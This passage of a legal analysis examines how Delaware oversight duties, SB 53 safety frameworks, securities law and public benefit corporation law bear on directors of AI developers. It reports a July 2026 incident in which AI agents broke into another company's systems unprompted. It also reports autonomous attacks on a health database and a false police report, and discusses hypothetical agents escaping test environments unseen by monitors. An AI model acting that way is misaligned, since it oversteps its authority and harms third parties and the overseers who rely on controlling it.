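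Chandler accepted that a plaintiff might win such a claim "under some set of facts", but did not say which facts. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) described the ruling as both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business risk. Although the firm had represented Citigroup's directors, later cases have supported that description.

The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to hold an AI developer's directors to account, because releasing a powerful model is also a bet made under uncertainty, and scientists' public warnings about AI are much like the warnings in Krugman's column.

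### SolarWinds and the missing law

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product and used the code to break into customers' systems. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and the company's stock lost almost 40% of its value.

The stockholders' complaint described an inattentive board. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity since the company went public in October 2018. One committee heard a briefing on it in February 2019 but never held a later discussion that it had scheduled. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019.

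Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the suit, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022). He agreed that cybersecurity is mission critical for a company that provides services online, but the stockholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law. They cited SEC guidance on what companies must disclose about cybersecurity and a nonbinding guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Neither legally required the company to protect its systems in a particular way.

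The rest of the claim failed on familiar grounds. The board had given two committees responsibility for the subject, which was at least a minimal reporting system. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. Glasscock treated the 2019 briefing as oversight rather than a warning.

Glasscock also doubted that directors' failings were closely enough connected to a crime committed by outsiders. A 2021 ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott had raised the same difficulty, because Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than its perpetrator. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for business risk alone, but found that no Delaware court had yet imposed such liability. According to Stanford Law School, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal.

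### Massey and the knowing breach

A board that knows its company is breaking the law is in a different position. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. In 2009, federal inspectors had issued 48 orders withdrawing miners there because of repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate. Massey had earlier pleaded guilty to criminal charges over willful safety violations and falsified evidence. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had said it was silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did.

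In *Massey Energy Company* (2011), stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to block Massey's sale to a competitor, arguing that the price left out the value of their oversight claims against the directors. Leo Strine, who later wrote the *Marchand* opinion, declined to block the sale but had little doubt that the oversight claims would survive a motion to dismiss.

Massey's directors pointed to their safety initiatives and to figures that put the company's violations near the industry average. Strine answered that directors of a company with a record of violations can't rely on the appearance of activity while the violations continue. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if the company makes money from it.

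The stockholders never got to prove their case because the merger ended their ownership of Massey, and with it their right to sue on the company's behalf. The court eventually dismissed the claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*.

Strine's principle applies easily to AI. Suppose a developer's directors learn that the company is violating the framework it must follow under California's SB 53, calculate that the penalty would cost less than a month's delay, and let the violation continue. The business judgment rule would not protect a decision made on that basis, and board minutes recording the calculation would be the stockholders' best evidence.

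### The case that AI safety is covered

Those who think the duty extends to AI usually begin with how central safety is to the business. The Stanford essay *The Ungovernable Machine* focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes how it improves itself, each round makes the next more effective, and people review little of the process. The essay argues that if a company's core products depend on such a system, its safety and controllability could plausibly count as mission-critical. A failure would spread to every product built on the system.

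The essay also tries to show how bad faith could be proved. It argues that systems nobody can oversee often result from deliberate choices, such as turning off tamper-proof logs to gain speed or letting a model put its own code changes into use without a person's approval. A claim would be strongest if directors had heard that particular design decisions would make the system impossible to monitor and had gone ahead without requiring controls.

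Because of SolarWinds, the essay urges companies' lawyers to present self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance and safety rather than efficiency. Following this advice would be good for the public, but the lawyers have an incentive to ignore it, because describing the AI this way would make it easier to plead a later claim against their directors.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on his 2026 paper, visiting Boston University law professor Pierluigi Matera argues more modestly that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but alters how directors prove their good faith. Companies increasingly use AI to detect fraud, security problems and legal violations, and these systems determine which warnings reach the board. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never receive, but they can ignore evidence that the monitoring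 has stopped working, such as a fall in alerts while regulators and whistleblowers report more trouble. Matera regards such evidence as a red flag in its own right.

Matera also thinks AI can become mission critical where a company's legal compliance depends on it. His examples are banks, health care companies and online platforms, so his argument applies only by extension to oversight of a model that could help make a weapon.

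Practicing lawyers have tended to be confident that the duty reaches AI. Coleman and his colleagues expect Delaware courts to apply the principles of *Marchand* and the first Boeing case to AI "without modification". In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso advise that directors must set up and monitor AI governance, particularly when AI is a "mission-critical business risk". But showing that a risk is mission critical is not always enough for a claim to survive, since Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical and still dismissed the claim.

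The comparison with food and aircraft is better, at least in the kind of harm involved. Contaminated ice cream and badly built planes hurt people who had no say in the company's decisions, as a dangerous model might. But Blue Bell and Boeing also had regulators and binding safety rules, which AI developers mostly lacked until recently. The new state laws narrow that difference, because a developer that departs from its published framework may now commit the breach of law that was missing in SolarWinds. Stanford Law School notes that nearly all the companies closest to building self-improving systems are Delaware corporations, and that the leading ones have their main operations in California, so the same directors have to deal with both states' laws.

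### The case against

The new statutes leave a lot of dangerous conduct lawful. A developer could write a loose framework, follow it faithfully, and release a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe. A stockholder would then have to challenge the decision to release the model, which looks much like Citigroup's decision to hold mortgages. The directors would answer that they had weighed the risk and accepted it.

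Standards are also unsettled. An ice cream maker can test for listeria, but experts don't agree on what would show that an AI agent is safely contained. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary, and Stanford Law School concedes that neglecting one of its controls would not by itself be a systematic failure of oversight. Coleman and his colleagues are confident that the duty applies, but say it does not make directors liable for flawed technology.

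If a criminal used a model to build a weapon, the developer would also argue that someone else committed the crime. This argument is weaker than it was for SolarWinds and Marriott, because hackers attacked those companies, whereas the developer would have supplied the tool. A judge might still find the connection to the board too remote.

A derivative suit recovers only what the company lost. Boeing and Blue Bell lost heavily from their safety failures. But if an AI model contributed to thousands of deaths and no court held its developer responsible, the company might lose little beyond legal fees and some customers, and its stockholders would have little to recover. The oversight duty therefore protects outsiders only to the extent that other laws, or the market, make the company pay for hurting them.

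In *AI IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D and O Risk* (August 2026), Walker Newell, who writes about directors' insurance, observed that derivative litigation "follows the money" and that the lawyers who bring such cases rarely get excited about a scandal that doesn't directly harm the business. In a catastrophe, however, the company's loss might be far larger than anything its directors or their insurers could pay.

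Some claims over lawful conduct remain possible despite these strong objections. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the 2026 Boeing test for a red flag covers "impending corporate damage" as well as illegality. Citigroup would therefore not be a complete defense if directors consciously ignored engineers who told them that a planned release would very likely ruin the company.

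### Applying the tests to the July 2026 incident

The attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems is the closest thing to a test case. Unlike in SolarWinds, OpenAI's own systems carried out the intrusion, so its directors could not describe the company as merely the victim of an outside criminal.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. Laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when no person told the agents to attack. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California's suit accuses the company of knowingly working without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. If the state proves this, stockholders would have much of what they need to show a legal violation, but they would still have to show what the directors knew.

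A claim that OpenAI had no reporting system would probably fail, because the Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management. A plaintiff would do better to look for red flags. The table applies the earlier rulings to several kinds of information that directors could have received before July. The examples are hypothetical because the public does not know what the directors had heard.

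| What directors might have known | Would it count as a red flag? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had warned publicly that AI agents might escape human control | No | The public warnings in Citigroup |
| Managers had briefed them on the risk of escape and were working to reduce it | Probably not | The SolarWinds briefing and the 2026 Boeing reports |
| Nothing, because a manager had received an engineer's complaint and kept it from them | Not for directors, though the manager might be liable | The SolarWinds password and the McDonald's ruling on officers |
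| Agents had already escaped from test environments, and the company's monitors had missed it | Probably | The first crash in the 2021 Boeing case |
| Lawyers had advised that the company was violating its SB 53 framework | Yes | Massey |

Since July, OpenAI's directors can no longer say they had no warning. The company called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported. If its agents caused similar harm again, stockholders could argue that the board knew from the first attack exactly what to fix.

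In their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite reports that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. The examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. An event that took place before July but came to light afterward shows that the problem was widespread, but not that directors ignored a warning about it.

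For directors of other developers, OpenAI's incident by itself is more like the bad news about other lenders in *Citigroup*. It becomes a red flag once they learn that their own models have done something similar.

After such a warning, directors acting in good faith would at least need to find out what happened and whether similar events had gone unnoticed. Boeing's directors decided not to investigate the first 737 MAX crash, and that decision later counted against them. OpenAI allegedly took days to discover the attack. On Matera's reasoning, that delay is a separate warning about the company's monitoring, which directors would miss if they asked only how the agents got out.

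They would also need legal advice on whether the company had violated its framework or had to report the incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so directors should ask whether the agents had deceived anyone. A sensible board would then give a named executive a deadline for repairs, have someone outside that executive's team test the repairs, and record its reasons if it let similar work continue in the meantime. Delaware law does not prescribe these steps, but a board that had taken them would look like Boeing's in 2024, while one that had only received a reassuring presentation would look more like Massey's.

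Even a board that behaved badly might avoid a claim for now because its company has not suffered the necessary loss. The intrusion harmed another company first, and Newell doubts that the cost of defending lawsuits is enough to support a derivative claim. Stockholders may therefore have to wait until OpenAI pays a judgment, settlement or fine, or loses business.

### The AI suits stockholders have filed

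Stockholders are already suing directors over AI, but not over catastrophic risk. The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (September 2026) found that AI-related suits against directors and officers most often allege "AI washing", meaning the company exaggerated what its AI could do or earn.

Newer derivative suits concern the material companies used to train their models. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a stockholder sued Adobe's leaders on April 24, 2026, after copyright holders had sued the company. A suit against 14 Microsoft directors and officers followed on June 30. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy, so the plaintiff is using the board's diligence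 as proof of its knowledge. Newell describes a similar case against Nvidia's directors and executives, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports one against Apple's.

Two stockholders have sued directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In September a pension fund for Oklahoma law enforcement officers accused them of ignoring a long series of privacy violations. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) reports that the complaint cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general over location tracking and other practices. On November 11 the second stockholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 directors and officers in federal court in San Jose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Rosen alleges that Alphabet trained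 models on pirated datasets and extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* adds that Rosen blames these practices for a costly "tidal wave of litigation".

The training and privacy suits all accuse the company of breaking the law. Rosen and the Apple plaintiff describe an unlawful business strategy that directors adopted or knew about. That is the theory in Massey, and Citigroup is no obstacle to it. The Oklahoma fund's account of repeated sanctions recalls Strine's warning to companies with a record of violations.

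The training suits also have weaknesses. Courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is illegal. Most of the companies have yet to pay anything substantial, and Newell calls the suits "placeholders" until they do. Anthropic is the exception, having agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had obtained improperly. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggested in comments reported in the ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* that the early suits may be "feelers" and that more could follow if the financial harm becomes more obvious.

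No ruling in any of these cases is known as of early December 2026. A ruling might not settle much in Delaware, because the Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet suits are in West Coast federal courts, whose decisions do not bind Delaware judges. Microsoft and Apple are also not Delaware corporations.

No stockholder is known to have sued directors over a safety framework or the July incident. In a copyright case, plaintiffs can point to a statute that the company may have violated and, since Anthropic's settlement, to a cost of $1.5 billion. A breach of a safety framework under SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million, so stockholders probably won't sue over a framework until an accident costs a developer far more.

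## Does adopting the framework raise or lower directors' liability?

Adopting an AI safety framework probably lowers directors' liability if they use it and raises their liability if they ignore it. A board that votes to weaken its framework may face less liability risk than one that keeps a strict framework and overlooks breaches, because Delaware judges ask whether directors did their job in good faith and rarely whether they did it well. No known Delaware ruling addresses an AI safety framework, so these conclusions rest on cases about other subjects, such as accounting, aircraft and bank fees.

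### How adoption protects directors

A framework that brings information to directors helps them answer the claim that they had no reporting system. For example, it could require managers to give a board committee the results of dangerous-capability tests every quarter, which is the kind of board-level reporting Blue Bell lacked. A framework that only tells engineers which tests to run doesn't provide that reporting, even if every director voted for it. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn wrote that directors who try to put a reasonable system in place and attend to it have met their baseline duty.

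Adoption also leaves a record, usually a draft of the framework, a memo explaining it and minutes of the discussion. A good framework adds to that record each time someone reports under it. Debevoise attributes part of the Boeing directors' success to papers that recorded each risk, its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response. Such papers matter most early in a lawsuit, when a stockholder may have little else to work from.

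The third protection is section 141(e), which lets directors rely in good faith on officers, employees and experts. When directors rely on an outside expert, they must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest condition.

A framework that requires a written assessment before each release gives directors something to rely on. Directors who read the assessment and accept its conclusion can invoke section 141(e) even if the conclusion was wrong, but they can't if they never received one. The protection may not cover advice outside an expert's competence, such as a biological weapons expert's view on whether an agent could escape onto the internet. Directors who know that a team's reports are unreliable, perhaps because it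 missed an earlier escape, would also struggle to show that they relied on its next report in good faith.

### A system that existed only on paper

Kandi Technologies, a Delaware corporation based in China, makes parts for electric vehicles. In March 2014 it admitted that its audit committee's oversight was weak and that it had poor controls over related-party transactions (deals with insiders and businesses connected to them). It promised to fix these problems. Three years later it announced that investors could no longer rely on its financial statements from 2014 through the third quarter of 2016.

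A stockholder sued Kandi's chief executive, the three members of its audit committee and three successive chief financial officers. The directors answered that Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department, an independent auditor and a code of ethics. In *Hughes v. Hu*, Laster (2020) refused to dismiss the claim, largely because of how the audit committee had spent its time. The committee met for 45 minutes and then 40 minutes in May 2014, for 50 minutes in March 2015 and for 30 minutes in March 2016. Two weeks after the 2016 meeting, its members signed a written consent approving more than $42 million in related-party transactions. The consent described the transactions very differently from the account the members had heard at the meeting.

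The minutes recorded that the committee had approved a new policy on related-party transactions. When the stockholder asked for the policy, Kandi did not produce it. The company had agreed that anything it had not handed over either didn't exist or was legally privileged, so Laster inferred that the policy didn't exist. He also rejected the directors' argument that they had relied on management. Section 141(e) allows reliance, he wrote, but the duty of oversight requires the board to do some monitoring rather than show "blind deference" to managers, especially after those managers have shown they can't report accurately.

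Laster contrasted Kandi with General Motors, whose directors had defeated an oversight claim after the company recalled 28 million vehicles over faulty ignition switches. The GM board had regularly reviewed the company's main risks and heard presentations on product safety. The stockholders could argue only that the board should have had a better system, which is not enough for an oversight claim.

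Kandi's directors also argued that the company had suffered no harm, since correcting the accounts did not change its net income. Laster held that the cost of the corrections, the damage to Kandi's reputation and the expense of defending lawsuits were enough harm at that stage. This weakens Newell's view of the AI copyright suits, which is that a company must lose more than its legal costs before stockholders can sue.

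In *Hughes*, the court ruled on the stockholder's allegations and did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith. *Three Is Not A Trend* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) argues that the ruling has limited reach because almost no audit committee behaves as Kandi's did. That may be true of audit committees, which have long experience and detailed rules to follow. Safety committees at AI developers are newer, and a board could easily approve a long technical framework in a short meeting and not discuss it again until the next version. If a stockholder later asked for the quarterly reports promised in the framework and the company had none, the framework would help prove the claim against the directors.

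### How adoption exposes directors

Directors who vote for a framework show that they knew catastrophic risk was central to the business, and they could hardly argue afterward that it was a technical matter for engineers. The vote adds little to the evidence against directors of some companies, which have already told investors about the risk. Anthropic's registration document states that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's directors could not plausibly deny knowing that safety was mission critical, regardless of who approved the Responsible Scaling Policy.

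A framework also gives plaintiffs a specific standard to cite. A stockholder can show that the company crossed a threshold the directors themselves approved, instead of having to persuade a judge that a release was reckless by some general standard.

The 2026 Boeing decision limits this argument. Reports showed debris in aircraft at levels above Boeing's own internal limit, but Zurn did not count them as a red flag because the pension funds had not linked the debris to the accident. Exceeding an internal limit is therefore not in itself a breach of duty. Directors of AI developers could rely less on the decision if the company exceeded a threshold for the same danger that later caused the harm, or one that SB 53 required it to stay within.

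Directors' greatest exposure comes from the warnings that a working framework produces. Directors must respond to a warning they receive, and the Regions Bank case suggests that a partial response may help little. A former in-house lawyer sent the board a draft complaint about illegal overdraft fees, and the bank later paid $191 million to resolve a federal enforcement action. The Delaware Court of Chancery, later summarizing its own ruling, called this complaint the critical red flag and added that the directors had other information that made it more salient. Yim and colleagues read the ruling to mean that several warnings can together amount to a red flag even if none would alone. A safety committee that receives a series of reports about minor escapes could face the same argument.

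The Regions board had hired a law firm to investigate. Ducayet and Armbruster conclude in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that an investigation does not automatically defeat an inference of bad faith if the board fails to correct the problem in time. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues report in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that the plaintiff wants the directors to repay the $191 million personally.

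Directors are better off receiving the framework's warnings and dealing with them, although all of this might lead a cautious lawyer to advise them to stay away from the framework. Teligent's directors defeated the red-flags claim partly because they had learned so little, but they still face the claim that they had no reporting system. Directors of a company whose central risk is catastrophic can't expect a judge to excuse them for never asking about it.

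### Changing a rule and ignoring one

The business judgment rule ordinarily protects a vote to amend a framework because the vote is a decision, and an exculpation clause protects even careless directors from paying damages. The rule does not protect a failure to monitor, because the directors have made no decision. In that case, a court will ask whether they knowingly neglected their duty.

In either case, a plaintiff who wants damages usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith, but the evidence differs. If directors discuss a proposed amendment, question the staff who wrote it and vote, the minutes show that they did their job. A lack of minutes suggests neglect if the directors adopted a strict framework and then held no meeting about it for two years. Zurn treated Boeing's production targets as business decisions.

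Directors may therefore be safer from liability if they vote to raise a threshold than if they leave it in place while the company breaches it. SB 53 strengthens the incentive to raise thresholds, because a release that breaches the published framework breaks the law, while releasing the same model, with the same dangers, may be lawful if the board raises the threshold first.

This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the purpose of the rules. Delaware fiduciary law governs directors' loyalty and care toward the company and its stockholders, and it lets directors decide how much risk the company takes. To stop boards from loosening thresholds, a law would have to set the thresholds itself.

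An amendment does not fully protect directors. It can't undo a past breach, and they must still monitor the company's compliance with the looser rule. The vote itself could also make them liable in three situations.

If most of the directors who voted to change a safety policy stood to gain personally, for example because the change released a bonus tied to a launch date, the business judgment rule would not apply and a court could examine whether the decision was fair to the company. Owning stock is not normally a conflict of interest, since the directors then gain only as other stockholders do. Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects certain dealings between a company and its insiders if all members of the board, or of a board committee, know the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors among them approve in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board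 has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it. It is unclear whether the section would cover a change of safety policy that happened to benefit an executive, but a board could sensibly follow the same procedure.

Directors also lose protection if they knowingly cause the company to break the law. For instance, they could not validly vote to keep a threshold in the published framework while telling managers to apply a looser one in private. But Zurn wrote that courts do not infer bad faith in hindsight when a director believed in good faith that she was acting lawfully.

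The last situation is a vote taken for a bad-faith reason. Directors may consider cost, competition and the launch schedule, and minutes that mention them are not damning. Minutes would be damning if they recorded that a model had already crossed the threshold and that the directors were rewording it so that nobody would have to report the crossing. The delay at Regions Bank, allegedly meant to protect revenue, is a similar case.

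### One incident at four companies

Four hypothetical Delaware companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, make similar AI agents and are large enough for SB 53 to cover them fully. Each company's framework, published under that law, forbids it to release an agent that escapes its test environment in more than 1 of every 1,000 trials. In May, all four companies' agents escape in 3 of every 1,000 trials.

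In July, after release, each company's agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down for two days. Each company pays $900 million in settlements, and a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. The table gives the likely outcome when the directors ask a Delaware court to dismiss the suit. No court is known to have decided such a case, so these outcomes are predictions.

| Company | What the board did | Likely claim | Likely defense | Likely result |
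|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Adopted the framework, received the May result, and delayed release until a new test came in under the limit | The directors ignored a red flag | They responded, and relied on the new test under section 141(e) | Dismissed |
| Birch | Adopted the framework two years ago and never discussed it again; managers released the agent without telling directors of the result | The directors made no good-faith effort to monitor | The company had a framework and staff to carry it out | Probably survives |
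| Cedar | Left the framework to executives, who told directors about safety when they chose to and did not mention the result | The board had no reporting system of its own | No law required a board vote, and managers had controls | Probably survives |
| Dogwood | Received the May result and voted in June to raise the limit to 5 per 1,000, after hearing from its safety staff; published the change and its reason before release | The directors weakened the limit in bad faith | The business judgment rule and exculpation | Probably dismissed |

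Alder's directors are in much the same position as Boeing's in 2024. They learned of a problem through their system and acted on it. The disaster shows that the repair was inadequate, but an inadequate repair does not amount to bad faith. Their protection depended on that response. If they had read the May result and let the release go ahead anyway, they would have known that the company was breaking its published framework, and they would be in the worst position of any board in the example.

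The outcome for Birch is harder to predict. Its stockholder would rely on *Hughes*, where a committee and written policies did not protect directors who gave them almost no time. Its directors would rely on *SolarWinds*, where the court dismissed the claim even though the two committees assigned to cybersecurity had barely discussed it. Two facts favor the stockholder. Birch broke a law by releasing the agent, whereas SolarWinds' stockholders could not identify a law the company had broken. The minutes of the adoption vote also show that Birch's directors knew how serious an escape would be. A red-flags claim would probably fail because the test result never reached the directors.

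Cedar's directors did nothing wrong by declining to vote on the framework. Their problem is that they relied on executives to decide what to tell them, as Blue Bell's directors did. If they had left the text to management but required a report of every test result, their position would be much closer to that of Alder's directors. A reporting duty can therefore protect directors more than a vote on the text does. At both Birch and Cedar, the executives who kept the result from the board could face claims of their own.

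Dogwood's directors knew about the escapes, loosened the rule and allowed the release, yet they would probably do better in court than Birch's directors, who left a stricter rule unchanged. If Dogwood's safety staff had advised that an agent with this escape rate could run safely with additional monitoring, the directors could rely on that advice even if it proved wrong. The claim against them might survive if the staff had instead warned that a serious attack was close to certain, and the minutes showed that the directors accepted this and voted for the change because a rival was about to launch. A judge could then find that they had consciously disregarded a coming disaster.

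### When a statement about safety misleads investors

Investors can also sue over what a company tells them about its framework. The main federal rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. DLA Piper (2026) notes that private investors can enforce it as well as the SEC. They must generally show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that it was important to a reasonable investor, and that they lost money as a result. Any damages go to the investors, unlike the money from a derivative suit, and the company usually pays much of the cost.

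Cooley (2026) observes that courts are applying familiar securities doctrines to claims about AI. One is puffery, the principle that no reasonable investor relies on vague optimism. Keystone counts about 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025 and says courts may treat a phrase such as "AI-driven" as puffery. "We are deeply committed to safety" would probably be puffery too, but "We completed every test our framework requires before releasing this model" would not, because it is either true or false.

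Many statements fall between these two. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* warns that statements that look like ordinary marketing, including claims about reducing risk, may count as verifiable statements of fact. "We follow our Responsible Scaling Policy" describes present conduct, even though it sounds aspirational. If executives knew of a serious breach of the policy when they said this, investors would have a good argument that it was false.

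Promises about the future are legally safer than statements of present fact. A company that says it will pause if a model crosses a threshold, and later changes its mind, has not necessarily lied. Investors would have to show that it did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. Congress also protects many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings, and the protection does not cover statements of present fact.

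Precise definitions can protect a company too. Investors sued General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise for calling Cruise's cars "fully driverless" when remote staff sometimes assisted the cars. Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the claim failed because the companies had consistently explained that the phrase meant only that no safety driver was in the car, and had disclosed the remote operators. An AI developer that says a model is "below our threshold" has a stronger defense if it has published what the threshold means and how it tests models against it.

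Directors' risk of personal liability depends largely on which documents they sign and what they know, and a working framework increases what they know. In a case over the 737 MAX, an Illinois court found a strong inference that Boeing's chief executive had acted knowingly or recklessly, because he had helped prepare a bulletin that identified the software fault as a safety issue. A&amp;O Shearman's *Northern District of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* adds that he had been briefed on the problem before making the statements at issue. A director who read a report of a breach in March and then signed an annual statement in April claiming full compliance would face a similar inference.

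The risk is greater in a public offering. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes directors liable for material misstatements in a registration statement, and investors don't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them. Directors' main defense is to show that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the document was accurate. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its directors are exposed to this liability for any material misstatement about safety practices that its registration statement contained when it took effect. Checking that the company follows its framework is therefore part of their defense as well as part of their duty of oversight.

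Investors who can prove that a statement was false may still struggle to prove how much they lost because of it. In the class action over Boeing's door plug accident, investors alleged that 40 statements about safety had inflated the company's stock price. Debevoise's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Boeing* (2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed the order that had let them sue as a class. Stempel reports that the investors had not shown how to calculate damages across the class, or how much the statements had inflated the price at any particular time. In September, they asked the court to reconsider, according to Mealey's.

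Investors in an AI developer would face the same problem. They would have to estimate how much of its stock price depended on the belief that it followed its safety framework, and some investors might have paid more for a company that moved faster.

### Do liability fears make frameworks vaguer?

The incentives clearly favor vagueness in some places. Vague commitments are hard to breach, plaintiffs can't measure conduct against a threshold without a number, and courts dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements. Lawyers respond to these incentives, and the advice in Bloomberg Government is to document the basis for any measurable claim about AI and avoid superlatives the company can't support. The advice is sound, but the easiest way to follow it is to make fewer measurable claims.

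It is harder to show that companies have written weaker frameworks for this reason. The closest evidence from another field is Rodrigues and Stegemoller's research on codes of ethics, described earlier, which suggests that companies draft their codes so that they rarely need to disclose a waiver. This is evidence that companies adapt their rules to a disclosure requirement, but not that they do so because they fear lawsuits or that they would do the same with safety frameworks.

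Anthropic's registration document is more direct but ambiguous evidence of how a safety-minded company writes when investors can sue over its words. Securities law punishes a company for leaving out a serious risk, and the document contains an enormous number of warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is giving an opinion about tone. Even if he is right, Anthropic may have chosen that tone mainly to attract investors, and not because its lawyers were cautious.

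Companies also have reasons to make their frameworks precise. General Motors and Cruise won because they had defined their terms. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, and a very vague description might not comply. Detail also helps directors, because a framework that doesn't specify who must report what to the board gives them little evidence of a reporting system.

Companies are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to be vague when they promise outcomes, such as keeping catastrophic risk below a stated level, because they may break such promises through no fault of their own. The pressure should be weaker when they commit to procedures they control. A rule that managers must send the safety committee every test result within five days, and may not release the model until the committee has discussed it, is precise and easy to keep, and would have given the directors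 of Birch and Cedar the information they lacked.

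## Does public benefit corporation law make directors answer for changes?

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law gives directors more freedom to change a safety framework and adds little accountability. They have to consider the public as well as stockholders, but Delaware law protects almost any balance they strike if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. This protection covers a board that weakens its framework to keep up with a rival as well as one that gives up revenue to make a model safer.

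### The three-way balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, sets the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). Ordinary corporation law still applies to PBCs except where these sections add to it or change it, so PBC directors also have the duty of oversight.

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The statute does not rank these three or define "balance". A board could apparently put profit first in most decisions, as long as it considered the other two.

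Reducing harm can count as a public benefit, so preventing catastrophes would qualify. Most of the detail depends on the charter, and Anthropic's is broad. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 original, under which the company would develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A later version, reproduced in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changed the aim to humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic gave the same purpose in its October 2026 registration statement. A director could cite this purpose as a reason to delay a dangerous model, or to release it so that a responsible company stays at the frontier.

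Under Section 365(b), directors owe outsiders no duty based on the public benefit or on the company's effect on them. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for its losses under other laws, but it could not sue the directors for giving patients too little weight.

The same section contains a safe harbor. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is a very low bar, because a decision fails it only if no sensible person would approve. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the provision as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

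Section 365(c) protects directors who do not qualify for the safe harbor, for example, because they did not inform themselves. Unless they have a conflict of interest, a failure to meet the balancing requirement does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the charter's exculpation clause or decides whether the company may cover their legal costs. Owning stock is not normally a conflict. A charter can remove this protection, but few directors would have a reason to propose that. The Delaware General Assembly made the protection the default in 2020. Under the original 2013 PBC statute, directors had it only if the charter granted it.

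A stockholder who proved that directors had never thought about the public would therefore usually collect no damages from them. But the safe harbor, like the business judgment rule, covers only decisions, so it would probably not protect directors who adopted a framework and then ignored it, as those of the hypothetical company Birch did.

### The first ruling on PBC directors

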